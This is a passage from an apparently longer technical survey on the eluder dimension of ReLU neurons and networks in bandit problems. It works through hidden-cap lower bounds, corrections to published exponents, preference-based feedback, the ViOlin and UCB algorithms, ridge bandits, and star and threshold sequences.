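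N ≥ 2 · (1/(2h))^((d−1)/2) = 2 · (R/(2√2·ε))^((d−1)/2).

This completes the proof that the eluder dimension of one neuron is exponential in d.

For d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 18.6 million, although the neuron has only 11 parameters. At the same scale, a linear function of 10 features has an eluder dimension of order 10·log 100, or about 46. Doubling d to 20 raises the neuron's bound to about 10¹⁵. The growth does not require a very fine scale. At height h = 0.1 the bound is 2·5^((d−1)/2), which is close to 10³⁵ for d = 100. When the dimension is this large, the general regret bound for optimistic algorithms guarantees nothing within any realistic number of rounds.

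### The two published exponents

Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues found the construction independently, but they state different rates. Li and colleagues' lower bound is

(R/(4ε))^(d/2) for ε below R/4,

which for d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01 is 25⁵, or about 9.8 million. Dong and colleagues' lower bound is of order ε^(−(d−1)), which would be 10¹⁸ for the same numbers if the constant were 1. Neither exponent agrees with the (d − 1)/2 of the direct count, and each proof has a slip in its packing step.

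The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩, so an inner product of at most 1 − h means a distance of at least √(2h). Li and colleagues use this distance correctly, but they then take the number of points on the sphere at mutual distance δ to be at least (1/δ)^d. That is the rate for a solid ball. The sphere has one dimension fewer, so the number of points on it grows like (1/δ)^(d−1). Dong and colleagues use the correct exponent, but they place the vectors ε apart, while caps of height ε require a distance of √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, two vectors 0.01 apart have an inner product of 0.99995. The function centred on one of them then has the value 0.00995 at the other, almost as much as at its own centre, while the proof requires it to be zero there.

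This is easy to check when d = 2, because the sphere is then a circle. For caps of height 0.0001, the vectors must be at least 0.01414 radians apart, so at most 444 fit on the circle. For the same height, Li and colleagues' formula gives 5,000 (with R = 2), and Dong and colleagues' rate gives 10,000 up to a constant.

No other arrangement of caps on the sphere can improve the exponent (d − 1)/2. Vectors at mutual angle φ are the centres of non-overlapping caps of angular radius φ/2. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018) states this equivalence in its general form. The total area of these smaller caps is at most that of the sphere, and each has area of order h^((d−1)/2) for fixed d. So N is at most of order h^(−(d−1)/2), the same rate as the lower bound.

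The eluder dimension itself can be larger, because its definition allows inputs inside the ball and requires agreement only with earlier inputs. Take spheres of radius 1, 1 − h, 1 − 2h and so on down to ½, which makes about 1/(2h) of them. On the sphere of radius r place the points r·u, where u runs through unit vectors whose inner products are at most 1 − 2h, and list all the points from the innermost sphere outwards. For the point r·u use the function

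relu(⟨u, x⟩ − (r − h)).

Its value at the point is h. It is zero at the other points of the same sphere, because ⟨u, x⟩ ≤ r(1 − 2h) ≤ r − h there. It is also zero on all the smaller spheres, where x has length at most r − h. Each sphere holds of order h^(−(d−1)/2) points, so the whole sequence has length of order h^(−(d+1)/2).

| Lower bound for one neuron | Power of 1/ε | For d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
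| Caps on a single sphere (best possible for that arrangement) | (d − 1)/2 | 4.5 |
| Li and colleagues | d/2 | 5 |
| Caps on nested spheres | (d + 1)/2 | 5.5 |
| Dong and colleagues | d − 1 | 9 |

Li and colleagues' rate for the eluder dimension is therefore correct when ε is small, and even slightly pessimistic, though their proof doesn't establish it. They state the same bound for the star number, but the nested spheres don't help prove it, because the functions for inner points are positive at some of the outer ones. Dong and colleagues' rate is correct if ε is the distance between the vectors, but unproven for d > 3 if ε is the size of the reward. All four rates are exponential in d, so the disagreement doesn't affect the main conclusion.

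### Leaky units and a second layer

Adding functions to a class cannot lower its eluder dimension, because every sequence that was independent for the smaller class is still independent for the larger one. The lower bound for a single biased ReLU neuron therefore applies to every network architecture that can represent one. This includes deeper ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so passing it through another ReLU leaves it unchanged.

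The leaky ReLU was a candidate for avoiding the problem. It replaces the flat part with a line of small slope a, so that ℓ(z) = z for positive z and ℓ(z) = a·z for negative z. A single leaky unit with a bias is a GLM with d + 1 features whose link has slopes between a and 1. The general bound for GLMs then shows that its eluder dimension is at most of order

(1/a²) · (d + 1) · log(R/ε),

which is polynomial in d. For a = 0.1, d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01 this is about 5,000, ignoring the constant.

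Putting leaky units into the cap construction shows that some dependence on a is unavoidable. The function for uᵢ is then slightly negative at the other vectors instead of zero, but never below −2a. Its squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε² as long as there are at most ε²/(4a²) earlier inputs. As a shrinks, more of the caps fit into an eluder sequence, until the number reaches its limit for the ordinary ReLU. For smooth links, *Eluder dimension* (2026) gives a lower bound that depends on the ratio of the link's slope at zero to its slope further out.

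With two layers, the leaky slope offers no protection at all. For every z,

relu(z) = (ℓ(z) + a·ℓ(−z)) / (1 − a²).

If z is positive, the bracket is z − a²z, and dividing by 1 − a² gives z. If z is negative, the two terms are a·z and −a·z, which cancel. So two leaky units in the first layer and a weighted sum in the second reproduce a ReLU neuron exactly. The weights in that sum are small for a = 0.1, about 1.01 and 0.10. Dong and colleagues conclude that the exponential lower bound holds for two-layer networks of leaky units, and they conjecture that with more layers it holds for a broader set of activation functions.

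### When the cap is the true reward

Learning is hard when the true reward is one of the caps. The long sequence alone doesn't make it hard, because its reference function is zero, and if the true reward were zero, all actions would be equally good and regret would be zero.

Suppose that it is f_u, multiplied as before so that its greatest value is just above ε, and that u is a uniformly random unit vector. Let the learner observe exact rewards without any noise. It may use any algorithm and as much computation as it likes. Until one of its actions lands in the cap, every observation is 0. Fix the algorithm's own random choices, if it makes any, and consider the actions it would take if all observations were 0. These actions do not depend on u. For each of them, the chance that the cap around u contains it is at most s, the fraction of the sphere that a cap covers. After n actions the chance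 that any has landed in the cap is therefore at most n·s. With probability at least one half, the learner has seen nothing but zeros after 1/(2s) actions, and this number is at least

(R/(2√2·ε))^((d−1)/2).

For d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 9.3 million actions. The learner loses at least ε in every round in which it misses the cap.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for a finite set of caps. They state it as order ε^(−(d−2)) observations and derive regret of at least order T^((d−2)/(d−1)) over T rounds. Their proof uses the same set of vectors ε apart, so these exponents need the same correction. By the argument above, the bounds become order ε^(−(d−1)/2) observations and regret of at least order T^((d−3)/(d−1)). For d = 10, the regret exponent falls from 8/9 to 7/9, and for large d the original and corrected exponents are both close to 1. Up to d = 5, the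 corrected regret bound is no stronger than the usual √T.

A simple search shows that the corrected rate is the best possible for noise-free rewards. The learner tries, one after another, the vectors that we picked to cover the sphere, with h = ε/R. If the best reward is above ε, the true function is positive on a cap higher than h, and such a cap contains at least one of the vectors. The learner thus finds a positive reward p after at most N trials. The function changes by at most R per unit of distance, so it is still positive, and therefore linear, at all points less than p/R away. Another d observations in that neighbourhood determine θ and b exactly, and the best action is θ/‖θ‖. The total is N + d observations, with N of order (R/ε)^((d−1)/2) for fixed d. A lower bound of order ε^(−(d−2)) therefore cannot be right when d > 3, although no method can avoid a search that is exponential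 in d.

The difficulty comes from the flat part of the ReLU, not its sharp corner. Dong and colleagues point out that squaring the neuron makes the reward smooth. This lowers the best reward in the cap, but the reward elsewhere is still exactly zero. If we replace the ReLU with a leaky unit, every observation reveals the value of ⟨θ, x⟩ + b, even far from the cap. Without noise, d + 1 well-chosen actions then identify the function, so for d = 10 we need 11 observations instead of millions. With noise, a slope of a = 0.01 makes the signal outside the cap 100 times weaker, and averaging the noise down to that level takes 10,000 times as many observations, which is the factor 1/a² in the GLM bound.

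This is good evidence that the large eluder dimension of ReLU networks can correspond to real difficulty. No better algorithm or analysis would make the worst case of this class easy. It is less clear how far the result applies to human preferences, because the hard reward functions are unusual. They describe a person who is indifferent between nearly all possible answers and cares only about a region so small that random attempts almost never reach it. A learner could follow a reward that increases gradually towards the best answers. The lower bound also assumes that the learner starts with no information about where the good actions are.

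### Comparisons instead of rewards

Comparing two actions reveals no more than observing both their exact rewards, because the rewards are enough to simulate the comparison. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) analyses the Bradley–Terry bandit. In this bandit, we can simulate a comparison of a with b by observing r(a) and r(b), then tossing a coin with bias σ(r(a) − r(b)). The result has the same distribution as a real comparison. Any algorithm that finds a good action with n comparisons can therefore find one with 2n exact rewards, so a problem that needs M rewards needs at least M/2 comparisons.

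In the example with 10 inputs, this means at least 4.6 million comparisons, about 150 times the 30,000 pieces of human feedback used to train InstructGPT. When both actions lie outside the cap, their rewards are equal, so each is equally likely to be preferred, whatever u is.

Comparisons are much less informative than exact rewards here. A single exact reward shows that an action lies in the cap. If the learner instead compares the best action with one outside the cap, the best action wins with probability σ(0.01), or 50.25%. That is 0.25 percentage points above chance, and it takes 40,000 repetitions just to reduce the standard error of the win rate to that size.

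Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from their regret bound that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. This is consistent with the lower bound. Their regret bound covers general reward classes and includes its own version of the eluder dimension as a factor, so it guarantees low regret only where that factor is small. In a class where learning from direct rewards already requires an exponential search, learning from preferences can be just as efficient and still require one.

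### The price of exploiting a gap

Foster and colleagues supply further evidence that the eluder dimension can measure a real cost. Besides their lower bound for logarithmic regret in contextual bandits with a gap Δ between the best action and the rest, they prove one that uses the policy eluder dimension, which depends only on the actions that policies choose and not on the size of the rewards. Fix a best policy π*. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of contexts, each paired with an action that π* would not take there, such that for every pair some policy in the class takes that action but agrees with π* in all the other contexts earlier in the sequence. Call this number e. For any policy class, any π* in it and any Δ below 1/8, Foster and colleagues construct a reward class with the following properties:

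- its functions have exactly the given policies as their best policies, and each has a gap of Δ in every context;
- any algorithm whose expected regret is at most ΔT/(32e) on all problems in the class has regret of at least order e/Δ on some problem in which π* is the best policy.

This is because a learner following π* must keep checking that π* is the best policy. In each context of the sequence, another policy could be the best one, and the learner cannot rule it out from the earlier contexts. Detecting a difference of Δ in noisy rewards takes about 1/Δ² trials of the alternative action. If π* is best, each trial adds at least Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ per context and e/Δ over the sequence.

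Caps give a large e with only two actions. Suppose the first action's reward is a cap function of the context whose maximum is 2Δ, and the second action's reward is always Δ. Among the contexts u₁, …, u_N, the policy for uᵢ takes the first action only at uᵢ and the second action at all the others. If π* always takes the second action, the policy eluder dimension is at least N.

The result holds only when an adversary chooses the contexts. If they come from a fixed distribution, the star number replaces the eluder dimension, though the star number of caps is also at least N. Foster and colleagues construct the reward class to prove the result, so another class with the same policies may be easier to learn. They also know of no matching upper bound in terms of the policy eluder dimension.

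The condition on the algorithm is a further restriction because it takes effect only after a very long time. For Δ = 0.005 and e = 18.6 million, ΔT/(32e) is less than T/10¹¹. The best worst-case regret for A actions and a finite class F is of order √(A·T·log|F|) when contexts come from a fixed distribution. With two actions and 18.6 million functions, this rate falls below ΔT/(32e) only after about 5·10²³ rounds, ignoring constants.

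The worst-case rate does not include the eluder dimension. In the same example, it gives a regret of about 180,000 after a billion rounds, while always choosing the worse action would give at least 5 million. Here the caps lie in the space of contexts, and the learner has only two actions to try in each context. The exponential search arises when the learner has to look for the cap among its own actions. Later work finds a similar role for the dimension in another kind of refined guarantee. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is fundamental to variance-dependent regret bounds for contextual bandits.

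## The view that the blow-up comes from optimism, not from the problem

On this view, a large eluder dimension often reflects the method more than the task. Learning is hard when the true reward is a hidden cap, as the large eluder dimension of a ReLU neuron suggests. But a class can have a long eluder sequence without being hard to learn. A learner that picks its actions differently from UCB may never encounter the long sequence, and UCB itself may encounter it without losing any reward.

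### Optimism when the true reward is linear

Dong and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is linear and UCB still explores for exponentially long. The actions are unit vectors in d dimensions, and the class consists of the functions

f(a) = (1/64)·⟨θ, a⟩ + α·relu(⟨u, a⟩ − 31/32), with α between 0 and 1,

where θ and u have length at most 1. A two-layer network can represent all of them. The second term is a cap of height at most 1/32 centred on u. In the true function α is 0 and θ has length 1, so the best action is θ itself, with a reward of 1/64. The learner observes rewards without noise and discards every function that disagrees with any of them, which gives the tightest possible upper confidence bound.

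A cap centred on a unit vector u is positive only at actions less than 1/4 away from u. Until the learner plays that close to u, the true linear function plus a full cap at u fits all the data. The upper bound at u is then at least 1/32 if the linear part is nonnegative there, which holds on half of the sphere. At an action the learner has played, the upper bound is the observed reward, at most 1/64. The functions change by at most 65/64 per unit of distance, so within 1/130 of an old action the bound is at most 3/128, which is below 1/32. UCB therefore plays no action within 1/130 of an old one until it has played within 1/4 of every point on that half of the sphere.

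Each round of this search eliminates very little. If the learner sees no bonus at an action, it can rule out only the caps centred within 1/4 of it. Their centres fill at most ½·(63/1024)^((d−1)/2) of the sphere, which for d = 10 is less than two millionths. The search therefore takes at least (1024/63)^((d−1)/2) rounds, or roughly 4^(d−1). That is about 280,000 rounds for d = 10 and 3·10¹¹ for d = 20, while a learner that considered only linear functions would need d observations. (In the published proof UCB searches the whole sphere. The proof overlooks that the linear part can be negative, which changes the count by a factor of about two.)

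For d = 10, the learner also earns at most half of the best reward in more than 150,000 of these rounds. Yet UCB plays the best action, θ, once it has essentially worked out θ, because that action then has the highest upper bound, 3/64. It earns 1/64 and then tries other actions because there might be a cap somewhere else. So the proof shows that UCB takes exponentially long to stop exploring, which is weaker than showing that it takes exponentially long to find a good action.

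Optimism may not be the cause of the blow-up. The class contains functions with a hidden cap, and their linear part gives no information about where the cap is. Any algorithm guaranteed to do well on the whole class must search for caps, even when the reward is linear, because it can't tell a linear reward from a capped one until it samples a point inside the cap.

UCB's flaw is that it searches even when it has almost no chance of success. With d = 10 and 10,000 rounds, no algorithm can find a randomly placed cap with probability above 2%. A learner that ignored caps would lose almost nothing on a linear reward, and would do about as well as any algorithm could on a reward with a cap. UCB keeps trying new directions for all 10,000 rounds. Over such horizons, this exploration brings almost no benefit for any function in the class, and the eluder dimension reflects how long it lasts.

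### Climbing instead of searching

The alternative that Dong and colleagues propose is ViOlin, short for "Virtual Ascent with Online Model Learner". It gives up on finding the best action and looks for a local maximum, an action that small changes cannot improve. In each round

- an online learner, which updates its predictions after every observation, supplies a probability distribution over the parameters of the model;
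- ViOlin plays the action with the highest average predicted reward under this distribution;
- it estimates the slope and curvature of the true reward at the previous action, along random directions, by trying a few actions extremely close to it;
- it scores the online learner on how well it predicted the rewards of the current and previous actions, the slope and the curvature.

Suppose these predictions are accurate and the true reward has a slope of size s at the previous action. The model then has nearly the same slope there. If the curvature never exceeds ζ, the model's maximum must be at least about s²/(2ζ) above its value at the previous action. Playing the action that maximizes the model raises the true reward by about as much, so the reward keeps rising until the slope is small. The same argument, applied to curvature instead of slope, shows that ViOlin doesn't get stuck at a saddle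 point. Rounds with poor predictions can undo some of the progress, but the online learner's total error limits how much.

This total error depends on the sequential Rademacher complexity, which determines how well a learner can predict outcomes one at a time. It measures how closely functions can match a sequence of random signs when each input may depend on the earlier signs. For two-layer networks, it is polynomial in the dimension and the size of the weights. An online learner only has to predict well on average at the actions it meets, whereas the eluder analysis considers every function that fits the past observations.

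Dong and colleagues measure performance by local regret, which compares each action with the worst approximate local maximum. An approximate local maximum is an action where the gradient has norm at most ε and the curvature is at most of order √ε in every direction. When the sequential Rademacher complexity grows like √T, local regret is at most of order T^(3/4)/ε². They show that ViOlin reaches an approximate local maximum with probability at least one half after about R·ε^(−8) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where R measures the complexity of the class. This bound is polynomial, but for ε = 0.1 it is 100 million times R.

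The method can help when the reward is linear with only s nonzero weights. The eluder dimension of this class is at least of order d, the number of inputs, even if s is tiny. ViOlin's regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(15/16)·s^(1/16), up to logarithms, so it barely depends on d. This is ordinary regret, because a linear reward on the unit ball has no bad local maxima. However, the bound grows almost as fast as T, and over a million rounds T^(15/16) is still about 420,000.

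ViOlin's local guarantee is vacuous for hidden caps. The slope and curvature are both zero on the flat part of a smoothed cap, so every action there counts as a local maximum. A learner that never finds the cap and gets no reward therefore has no local regret. The guarantee doesn't contradict the lower bound for a ReLU neuron because it replaces the goal of finding the global maximum with one that a learner can reach, finding a local maximum.

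ViOlin also needs noiseless rewards, because it computes slopes from differences in reward between almost identical actions. Dong and colleagues prove that some such condition is necessary. Their example has d possible linear rewards, each depending on a single coordinate, and standard Gaussian noise. The log of the number of functions is only log d, but every algorithm needs at least order d observations to find an approximate local maximum. Comparisons are inherently noisy, and no finite number of them gives the exact difference that ViOlin uses.

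When the reward is concave in the action, every local maximum is also a global one, so an algorithm that looks for a local maximum loses nothing. Dong and colleagues point out that a two-layer network gives a concave reward if all its second-layer weights are negative and its activation is convex and increasing. For such networks, ViOlin has ordinary regret of order T^(7/8).

### A neuron turned upside down

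The simplest network of this kind is a constant minus one ReLU neuron,

f(π) = 1 − relu(⟨π, θ⟩),

where the action π and the parameter θ lie in the unit ball. Foster and Rakhlin use it to show that the eluder dimension can be far too pessimistic. Changing the sign of a neuron leaves the size of all differences between functions unchanged, so the eluder dimension is still exponential in d. But the reward is now concave, and a result of Tor Lattimore on concave bandits bounds the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) of the class by a polynomial in d. This implies regret of order √(poly(d)·T). With the d⁴ in Lattimore's bound, it works out at about d^(5/2)·√T, ignoring logarithms. For d = 10 that falls below T after about 100,000 rounds.

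The example depends on which actions are available. If π can be any point in the unit ball, the learner can play the zero vector, which earns the maximum reward of 1 for every θ, so there is nothing to learn. Any action with ⟨π, θ⟩ ≤ 0 also earns 1, so a random action is optimal at least half the time.

To get a real learning problem, restrict the actions to the slice of the ball that consists of the points π = (x, 1)/√2, with x in the unit ball in d − 1 dimensions. Writing θ = (w, b), we get

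f(π) = 1 − relu(⟨w, x⟩ + b)/√2.

The last coordinate now acts as a bias. No action is best for every θ: if b = ‖w‖ > 0, only x = −w/‖w‖ earns the full reward of 1. The reward is still concave, and the cap construction works in the d − 1 dimensions of x. It gives an eluder dimension of at least

2·(1/(4ε))^((d−2)/2),

which is 3.9 million for d = 11 and ε = 0.01.

Flipping the sign of the neuron's output makes the caps harmless. If a function differs from 1 only on a small cap, that cap now contains the bad actions, and a learner loses nothing by never finding it. Some functions in the class do have a tiny region of good actions, because when b is slightly less than ‖w‖, the reward is 1 only near x = −w/‖w‖. But outside this region the reward is linear and increases towards it. More generally, if a concave reward is δ lower at one action than at the best action, and the two are at most 2 apart,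 the reward must rise at a rate of at least δ/2 towards the best action.

When there is no noise, unmodified UCB can do better than the eluder bound on this class, although Foster and Rakhlin write that this requires changing the algorithm. Whenever UCB plays a suboptimal action, the reward is below 1, so the neuron is active and the observation reveals ⟨π, θ⟩ exactly. Every function that remains consistent with the observations must then have the same inner product at that action.

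Suppose that UCB plays another suboptimal action π. Its upper bound there is at least the best reward, so some consistent function, with parameter θ′, has a higher value at π than the true function, with parameter θ. Hence ⟨π, θ′⟩ differs from ⟨π, θ⟩. But θ′ and θ have the same inner products with all the earlier suboptimal actions, so π cannot be a linear combination of those actions. UCB can therefore play a suboptimal action at most d times, and its total regret is at most d, or 11 in the example whose eluder dimension is at least 3.9 million.

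Here the pessimism comes from the eluder dimension, not the algorithm. The regret proof bounds each round's regret by the full width of the confidence set. For the upside-down neuron, that width can be large at millions of actions whose true reward is already as high as possible. Choosing these actions causes no regret, yet each one adds to the eluder dimension. The argument does not carry over directly to noisy rewards, because observations near the kink then determine the inner product only approximately.

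### The burn-in period of a cubic link

A more moderate example comes from Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*. In a ridge bandit, the mean reward of an action a in the unit ball is g(⟨θ, a⟩), where θ is an unknown unit vector and g is a known link function. The noise is standard normal. They scale g so that g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, and they assume that it is increasing, or else symmetric around 0 and increasing on the positive side. If g is linear, the best achievable regret is of order d√T. For the cubic g(z) = z³ it is

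min{ T, d³ + d√T },

again up to logarithms.

The extra d³ comes from what Rajaraman and colleagues call the burn-in period. Take d = 100. A random unit vector typically has an inner product of about 0.1 with θ, so its mean reward is 0.001. With noise of size 1, it takes a million observations, or d³, to bring the standard error down to 0.001. Until then the learner gets almost no reward. Once it has an action whose inner product with θ is at least one half, it can treat the reward as approximately linear and learn as in a linear bandit. The regret barely grows between one million and 100 million rounds, after which the d√T term is larger than the d³ term.

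The burn-in algorithm builds a good action from many weak ones. It draws random directions orthogonal to those already accepted and accepts each one whose inner product with θ is at least 1/√d. The sum of m accepted directions, rescaled to length 1, has an inner product of at least √(m/d) with θ. For d = 100, 25 directions are enough to reach 0.5. The algorithm tests a candidate by adding some of it to the sum of the accepted directions, because the cubic is steeper where the inner product is larger. Raising the inner product from 0 to 0.1 changes the reward by 0.001, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes it by 0.091. Detecting the larger change takes only about 120 observations, so nearly all of the million observations are used to find the first few directions.

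UCB makes no use of this partial progress. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for every Lipschitz link of the kind they consider, UCB with the usual least-squares confidence set needs at least

d / g(1/√d)²

observations, up to logarithms, to get beyond the burn-in, provided that it breaks ties between equally promising actions in an unlucky way. For the cubic this is d⁴, or 100 million when d is 100, compared with d³ for the best algorithm.

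The reason is that the confidence set must allow total squared errors of order d, since the parameter has d dimensions. If a parameter is nearly orthogonal to all past actions, its predicted rewards for them are of order d^(−3/2). The true rewards are of the same order, so each past action adds only about d^(−3) to the squared difference, and the parameter stays in the confidence set for about d⁴ rounds. The upper bound at the action matching this parameter is 1, the maximum reward, so UCB can keep choosing such actions even though their true rewards are close to zero.

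The eluder analysis correctly predicts how UCB performs here. A cubic in d inputs is linear in about d³/6 products, so its eluder dimension is at most of order d³ up to logarithms. With log N of order d, the general regret bound is of order d²√T, which falls below T only after d⁴ rounds. However, this bound overstates the difficulty of the problem itself by a factor of d.

Optimism shares this weakness with algorithms that access the data only through a regression oracle, a subroutine that returns estimates of θ with a guaranteed bound on their total squared prediction error. These include the algorithms behind the upper bounds on regret in terms of the DEC. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the same lower bound for algorithms of this kind. An oracle that always returned the zero vector would be useless, but its squared error would be only about g(1/√d)² per round, so it would stay within an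 error budget of order d for d/g(1/√d)² rounds. An algorithm may still do well with a better oracle, but this can't be proved from the error guarantee alone.

For the links |z|^p with p ≥ 2, the gap between the best algorithm and UCB is at least a factor of d. This is a real inefficiency, but it is polynomial, so ridge bandits do not show that optimism turns an easy problem into an exponentially hard one. Their general lower bound also confirms that some links are hard for every method. For any algorithm, the burn-in takes at least order

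d · ∫ d(z²) / g(z)²

observations, where the integral runs from about √(log T / d) to ½. For the cubic it gives d³. If g is zero up to ½, as it is for a neuron with a large negative bias, the integral is infinite unless log T is of order d. The burn-in is then exponential in d.

### ReLU networks without a bias

The hidden caps depend on the bias. Xu, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks*, leave it out and obtain regret of order √T for rewards of the form

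f(x) = Σᵢ relu(⟨θᵢ, x⟩), i = 1, …, k,

where x can be any unit vector in d dimensions. They note that the lower bounds of Dong and colleagues make some restriction on the network unavoidable. Not all of their assumptions have to do with caps, though.

| Assumption | What it does | Does it rule out hidden caps? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, and every unit vector is an available action | Each neuron is active on exactly half of the actions | Yes |
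| All output weights equal 1 | Neurons cannot cancel each other | Yes, for caps built from several neurons |
| Every θᵢ has length 1 | No neuron is too weak to detect | No |
| The θᵢ are a minimum distance apart, also after changing signs | The learner can tell the neurons apart | No |

With the first two assumptions, the reward is positive on at least half of the sphere, so the learner soon sees a positive reward. The restriction on length instead concerns weak neurons. Detecting a neuron of length δ takes about 1/δ² observations, but missing it reduces the reward by at most δ per round, so weak neurons do not make the problem exponential.

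In its first stage, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues plays random actions and fits the network by least squares. In its second stage, it uses the fitted network to fix which neurons are active at each action, then learns the rest with a linear UCB algorithm in dk dimensions. The fit may return −θᵢ instead of θᵢ, but relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so this sign error changes the reward only by a linear function, which the second stage can learn. Optimism works well in the second stage because the first stage has removed the nonlinearity.

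The first stage must be accurate enough to identify the active neurons at the best action x*. The accuracy needed, and therefore the regret bound, depends on the gap, which is the smallest value of |⟨θᵢ, x*⟩| over all neurons. If the gap were zero, x* would lie exactly on a kink. Xu and colleagues prove only that the gap is positive, but a short calculation shows that it is at least 1/(2k). The greatest reward is the length of the longest vector s that is a sum of some of the θᵢ, and x* points in the direction of s. Removing a neuron from the sum cannot make it longer, so ‖s − θᵢ‖² ≤ ‖s‖², which means that ⟨θᵢ, s⟩ ≥ ½. Adding one of the other neurons cannot make it longer either, so for those ⟨θᵢ, s⟩ ≤ −½. Dividing by the length of s, which is at most k, gives the bound. The gap is therefore at least 0.05 for ten neurons, and it does not introduce an exponential factor into the regret bound.

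The estimation guarantee for the first stage is much weaker in practice than the √T rate suggests. The error bound falls only as n^(−1/8), where n is the number of random actions, so halving it takes 256 times as many actions. The bound also has a leading factor of 727. If we set the theorem's one unspecified constant to 1, the bound for one neuron in ten dimensions falls below 0.1 only after about 10³³ actions.

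At least for a single neuron, that number comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. If the learner plays an action x and its opposite −x, the difference between their rewards is relu(⟨θ, x⟩) − relu(−⟨θ, x⟩) = ⟨θ, x⟩, which is linear in θ. Without noise, 2d actions therefore determine the neuron. With noise, estimating θ is an ordinary linear regression. Comparisons work just as well, because under the Bradley–Terry link a person prefers x to −x with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩), which is a generalized linear model with d known features.

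Even so, the eluder dimension of this class is exponential. The unit vectors include the points (x, 1)/√2 with x of length 1, where the last coordinate of θ acts as a bias. This gives the same caps as before, with the neuron θ = (0, …, 0, −1) as the reference, since it is zero at all of these points. For d = 11 and ε = 0.01 the eluder dimension is again at least 3.9 million, although 22 noise-free observations determine the neuron. A learner restricted to these points would face the hidden-cap problem, but one that can also play their opposites avoids it. The eluder dimension is still large because its definition uses the worst sequence of inputs, regardless of what the learner could have found out from other inputs.

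A newer paper, *Nonlinear Bandit* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider class of rewards. It mainly studies noise with occasional extreme values, but it also proves sublinear regret for general smooth rewards with a single best action x*. The reward at every action x must be at least C₁·‖x − x*‖^C₂ below the maximum, where ‖x − x*‖ is the largest difference in any coordinate. If the noise has finite variance, the regret is of order T^((γ+1)/(γ+2)), with γ = (d + 3)(C₂ − 1) + 1. For d = 10 and C₂ = 2, the exponent is 15/16.

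Hidden caps meet the condition with C₂ = 2 and a small C₁, because the shortfall is at least half the squared distance from the centre inside a cap and constant on the flat part. Zheng and colleagues can include such functions because their bound allows the exponent to approach 1 as d grows. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the lower bounds for ReLU neurons and does not show that the exponential search can be avoided.

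### Whether anything reveals the good actions

One can decide which view applies to a class by checking whether it contains functions whose good actions occupy a tiny region, with nothing elsewhere to show the learner where that region is. Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code" example shows that the test would give wrong answers without the second condition.

Suppose there are A = 2²⁰ ordinary actions, about a million, with rewards between 0 and 1, and only one of them may be good. There are also 20 special actions with mean rewards of 0 or −1, which encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary. The problem is easy for a learner that plays the special actions, even though they are known to be bad. It can identify the best action by trying each special action a few times, with total regret of order log₂A · log(log₂A/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For δ = 0.01,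 that is about 150. UCB never tries the special actions, because no function in the class gives them a positive reward. It has to search through the ordinary actions, so its regret over T rounds is of order √(A·T), or about 32 million when T is a billion.

The test also has intermediate cases, such as leaky neurons and the cubic link, in which the other actions give a weak signal. Averaging out the noise then takes many samples, but the number is polynomial in d. The problem becomes exponentially hard only when the signal is zero, as it is for a ReLU cap, or shrinks exponentially with d.

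Ordinary ReLU networks have biases, so as a class they fail the test. But the true reward may still be easy to find, as in the example with the linear reward. A theorem could use this by excluding the caps from the class, as Xu and colleagues do, or by guaranteeing low regret only when the true reward gives some signal away from its best actions.

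## When the eluder dimension is finite

Hidden actions and thresholds both produce long eluder sequences. If the functions in a class take only two values, every long eluder sequence contains a long sequence of one of these two types. Li and colleagues proved this with a theorem about coloured graphs. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) then gave a simpler condition for the dimension to be finite and extended it to real-valued functions. For most neural network classes, this extension settles whether the dimension is finite.

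### Stars and thresholds

Suppose that every function has the value 0 or 1 at every input. Two functions then either agree at an input or differ by 1, so the scale ε does not matter as long as it is below 1. Fix a reference function f*, and take inputs x₁, …, xₘ and functions f₁, …, fₘ such that each fᵢ differs from f* at its own input xᵢ. They form

- an eluder sequence if each fᵢ agrees with f* at all earlier inputs;
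- a star sequence if each fᵢ agrees with f* at all the other inputs;
- a threshold sequence if each fᵢ agrees with f* at all earlier inputs and differs from it at all later ones.

The eluder dimension, the star number and the threshold dimension are the greatest lengths of these sequences. The tables below show sequences of length 6 when f* is the zero function. A question mark means either value is allowed.

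| Eluder | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 |

| Star | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
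| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

| Threshold | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ | f₅ | f₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₅ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
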